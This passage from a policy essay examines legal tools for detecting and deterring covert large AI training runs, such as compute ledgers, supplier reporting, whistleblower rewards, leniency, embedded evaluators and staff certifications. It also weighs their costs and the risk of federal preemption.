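A signed digital ledger would make these records hard to alter undetected. Each day, the company's computers would log every job, the chips it used and how long it ran. They would then compute a hash, a short code derived from that day's entries and the previous day's hash, and send it to the regulator. If someone later altered an entry, the hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match the regulator's copies. The regulator would hold only the hashes, so it would learn nothing about the company's research unless it asked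 to see the entries.

The ledger cannot show whether an entry was true when it was made, so inspectors would have to compare the ledger with the hardware. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, which gives it 2.4 million chip-hours a day, but its ledger accounts for only 2.1 million. Over 100 days, the gap is 30 million chip-hours. By the earlier estimate, that is more than enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but not for one of 10^26. The developer might reply that some chips were idle or broken. The law should therefore require it to log idle time too, and inspectors could check its explanation against the electricity bill.

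The penalty for a missing record has to be close to the penalty for an illegal training run, because otherwise an offender would delete the record and accept the smaller penalty. Britain punishes drivers who refuse an evidential breath test about as severely as those who fail one, for the same reason.

### Who should have to explain a missing record

Lawmakers could go further and presume that a company with missing records has trained an illegal model, unless it proves otherwise. But this could punish many innocent companies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies hide an illegal training run, and 8 of those 10 have gaps in their records. If software faults and careless staff cause similar gaps at 2 percent of the other companies, about 20 innocent companies will have gaps too, and only 29 percent of the companies with gaps will be guilty.

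Such a presumption would probably be unconstitutional in an American criminal trial. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that a judge cannot tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent, because the prosecution must prove every element of the crime. Jurors can draw conclusions from a missing record if the rest of the evidence supports them. Legislators have more freedom to create presumptions in civil cases. The European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions in criminal cases within reasonable limits.

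There is still a good argument for making the company explain the gap, because it controls the evidence and can keep records cheaply, while the state may have no other way to learn how the chips were used. The fairest solution is probably to make the missing record a separate offence, with a defence for companies that can show an innocent cause. The state would still have to prove the hidden run. In a civil case, a gap could count against the company if independent evidence, such as high power use, suggested that the chips had been in use.

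### Reports from cloud and chip suppliers

A developer can falsify its own records more easily than its suppliers' records. Tax collection shows how useful independent reports can be. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people fail to report about 55 percent of income when the agency receives little or no information about it from others. The figure falls to about 6 percent when banks and others report most of the income. It is about 1 percent for wages, which employers report and withhold tax from.

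A compute law could require chip makers and resellers to report large sales, and cloud providers to verify each customer's identity and report the chip-hours that customer uses. The regulator would then compare these figures with the developers' declarations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. A similar rule would have to cover domestic customers too to deter covert runs by American developers.

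Customers could try to avoid attention by splitting a run among several providers. Bank customers in the United States have long used the same tactic to avoid the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Congress made this a crime, and could do the same for chip rentals. The reporting threshold would also have to be low enough to cover each part of a split run. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million. If a customer divided it equally among ten providers, each would receive at least $1.2 million, so a threshold of $1 million per customer would require all ten to report.

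Reporting requirements can fail by producing too many reports. American banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, partly because they fear punishment for missing something, and investigators cannot look closely at most of them. Reports triggered by a fixed amount of compute should be easier to manage, because far fewer customers spend millions of dollars on chips than make suspicious payments.

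Supplier reports would mainly help detect undeclared clusters. They would be less useful against a developer that uses its own declared chips, because the supplier knows about the sale but not how the buyer uses the chips. The smuggling cases suggest that the reports would also miss some chips that pass through foreign resellers.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects, and suggests copying the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects, lets them report anonymously and protects them from retaliation. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

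A similar programme for AI would need much larger fines than SB 53 provides. The SEC pays rewards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 would not qualify. Even without that threshold, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, which would not compensate many AI engineers for losing their careers. By contrast, a $600 million fine would produce a reward of $60 million to $180 million.

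Rewards this large could make it hard to keep a big project secret. In the earlier example of a 30-person team, if a reward raised each person's chance of reporting the run from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one would report it would rise from 79 to 96 percent. For a team of five, it would rise from 23 to 41 percent. A reward would also help offset the loss that employees who own shares in the company suffer when they report it.

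Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine might lead some people to invent accusations, or to wait for the violation to grow so that their share is larger. The SEC pays only if the information leads to a successful case, and can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. An AI programme would need another safeguard, because a percentage pays least for early tips, which are the most useful. If an engineer reports a training run on its third day and the state stops it, the fine may be small, and a guaranteed minimum payment would ensure that the engineer is still rewarded.

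Employees also need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law's special protections cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data centre technician or an accountant who pays the power bills would usually not be covered, although either might notice a hidden run.

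California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but a covert run may not currently violate any law. A duty to register runs would strengthen these protections by giving employees a clear violation to report. AB 1 would strengthen whistleblower protections directly, and it would help most if it covered contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

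### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities use leniency to turn members of a cartel against each other. The first company to confess and cooperate can avoid punishment, while the others can still be fined. In 2016, the truck maker MAN escaped a European fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed a cartel, and four other manufacturers paid a total of €2.9 billion. After the US Justice Department made its leniency policy more generous in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

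A covert run usually involves only one company, so there may be no other company to confess first. Leniency would therefore have to work mainly on individuals. Immunity would be worth little to an employee with only a 1.5 percent chance of conviction, as in the earlier example. But if one member of a 30-person team thinks each of the others has a 5 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one of them will is 77 percent. That gives the employee a strong reason to confess first. Rewards would make colleagues more likely to report, so leniency and rewards should work better together than separately.

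An insider who confesses can help prosecutors as well as investigators by explaining who ordered the training run and where the evidence is. But granting immunity in exchange for a confession may let someone who knowingly helped train an illegal model go free. Lawmakers could make this easier to accept by excluding whoever ordered the run and protecting only the first person to come forward. American cartel policy similarly denies leniency to a company that clearly led the cartel.

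A company could also receive leniency if it discovered a secret training run by its staff and reported it promptly, but it would have to surrender the model and any profits. Otherwise, a developer could complete the run, use the model for research and confess once it had what it wanted. California could not guarantee immunity from federal prosecution, so state and federal authorities would need to coordinate before anyone could safely rely on an offer of leniency.

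### Inspectors inside the company

AB 1 would place evaluators chosen by the state inside large frontier developers. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would define these as frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 defines them by revenue. Under AB 1, almost any developer that did a 10^26 FLOP training run would count as large, because the run alone would cost at least $120 million. A company could do a 10^25 FLOP run and spend less than $100 million a year.

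The bill would also require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services could respond by ordering a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. The power to suspend matters because independent evaluators can currently warn about a dangerous system but cannot stop it, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out.

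The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors can observe daily operations and talk to staff, but they do not catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had misled the regulator, and paid $28 million to settle a criminal investigation.

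An AI evaluator would need access to the compute ledger, power meters and staff. The evaluator might still miss a secret cluster elsewhere, but might notice that several researchers had no visible project or that a model was suspiciously good. Scher proposes testing models for capability gains that their declared development cannot explain. These tests can only identify models that need investigation, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a model should be.

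Evaluators often depend on the companies they assess. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on LessWrong, describes them as subordinates who rely on developers for access to models and who help with the developers' public relations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. California has started to address the problem with two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

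Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a shared fund. Evaluators would then depend less on a single client but would still depend on the industry, especially since the plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to start the fund. The nuclear regulator's approach is better because it charges the plants fees but employs the inspectors itself. AB 1's evaluators would also need a waiting period before taking a job with a developer they had inspected.

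Even well-designed inspections may take time to become reliable. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the advocacy group Fathom traces how financial auditing developed over decades, through the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 and the reforms after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. AI evaluators will have to start with far less experience and weaker standards than financial auditors have.

### Signed statements from staff

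Prosecutors may struggle to prove what an executive knew about a covert run. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, confirming that the organisation is not conducting or planning banned research. Under a registration law, the employees could confirm that the company had declared every run above the threshold. An executive who knowingly signed a false statement could be convicted of doing so, even if prosecutors could not prove who had ordered the run.

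American company law offers a precedent. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and chief financial officers have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false report face up to 20 years in prison. But the certification requirement does not guarantee convictions. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud and a jury acquitted him.

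A company could also collect honest signatures from employees who don't know about a secret training run. If only 30 of a developer's 1,000 employees know about the run and the company picks five signatories at random, there is an 86 percent chance that none of the five knows about it. The law should therefore specify who signs, such as the heads of training, data centres and chip purchasing, and require them to make reasonable enquiries first. If someone refuses to sign, the company should have to tell the regulator.

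Scher expects signed statements to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent offender. They may still deter a hesitant manager, because keeping quiet about a training run is easier than signing a false statement about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a related measure, in which a company, before acting on an important decision, records who made it and who challenged it. A supervisor would see the full record, but the public would not learn the challengers' names, so junior employees could object more safely. A record naming whoever approved a training run could be more useful to a prosecutor than a general statement signed three months later.

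### A specialist tribunal

A court can appoint its own expert on compute, but that expert leaves when the case ends. A permanent tribunal would build up knowledge over many cases and could settle recurring questions, such as how to count an abandoned training run. The US Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears disputes over nuclear licences, usually sits in panels of one lawyer and two technical experts. An AI tribunal with similar panels could review an emergency shutdown within days and examine trade secrets in private.

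A specialist tribunal could improve the state's chance of winning, but judges who understood the technology would also be better at spotting weaknesses in the state's estimates of compute. A more serious problem is that defendants in the United States have a right to a jury in criminal trials and, after *Jarkesy*, in some civil penalty cases. Congress could avoid this problem by limiting the tribunal to licences, inspections and stopping orders. Prosecutors would still have to prove a crime to a jury, though they could call some of the same witnesses.

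Specialist judges may also become too close to the industry, particularly if they have worked for AI companies or hope to. Fixed terms, a ban on owning shares in developers and the right to appeal to an ordinary court would reduce this risk. Appeals would add delay, but a stopping order could remain in force until the appeal was decided.

### Why liability and insurance do less

Strict civil liability does little about a hidden run that has not yet harmed anyone, because no one has damages to sue for. The developer would be liable only for later harm, and perhaps only if victims could trace it to a model they had never heard of.

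Suppose a company thinks its secret model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that victims would have a 50 percent chance of tracing the damage to the company. The expected liability is $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion gain. It would be lower if the company could not pay the full $100 billion. By contrast, a penalty for failing to register would apply from the first day of the run, as would a failure-to-prevent offence based on the unauthorised run itself.

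Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness, because an AI insurer would not know about a secret cluster. The United States has required owners of nuclear reactors to have financial cover for accidents since 1957, and they now also share the cost of a major accident at any plant. That system works partly because nobody can hide a nuclear power station. An AI insurer could still make concealment harder at declared sites by insisting on inspecting the compute ledger.

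### Costs, capture and federal preemption

The proposals differ greatly in how much they intrude on lawful work. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use verification for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Protecting whistleblowers carries little of this risk. Giving inspectors access to code and messages carries more, and so do emergency orders, which an administration could misuse against a developer it disliked. Prompt court review would reduce the risk of misuse.

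A national register of large clusters would also create a security risk, because it would interest foreign spies, who might try to recruit an inspector. The regulator could reduce this risk by storing only hashes and total chip-hours and leaving detailed logs with the company. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law already lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security if they justify the redactions. A similar rule could protect a public register, as long as the regulator could see the full version.

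The burden on small developers depends mainly on the threshold. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs roughly $12,000 to $56,000, so the approval rule from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues could affect many university projects. Their proposed agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. They chose low thresholds because they want to prevent superintelligence worldwide. A domestic law aimed at frontier companies could start at 10^25 FLOP and exempt most small developers.

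Some critics see such laws as regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to burden their smaller competitors. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 meaningfully restrict only frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a strong answer for now, but a large developer can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold.

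Companies may have more to gain by weakening the rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. Developers could similarly support a register in public while lobbying to remove the penalties that would make it effective. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats SB 53 as a first step and concludes that California needs stronger evaluators and better information about serious incidents.

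Congress could block much of this work. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years, could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and control. General laws against fraud or retaliation might survive, because the draft covers only laws that specifically regulate AI model development. A federal law would be better for some of the proposals, such as collecting reports from chip suppliers across the country and offering immunity from federal charges. But if Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, developers would have time for about ten consecutive 100-day training runs before states could enforce their own rules again.
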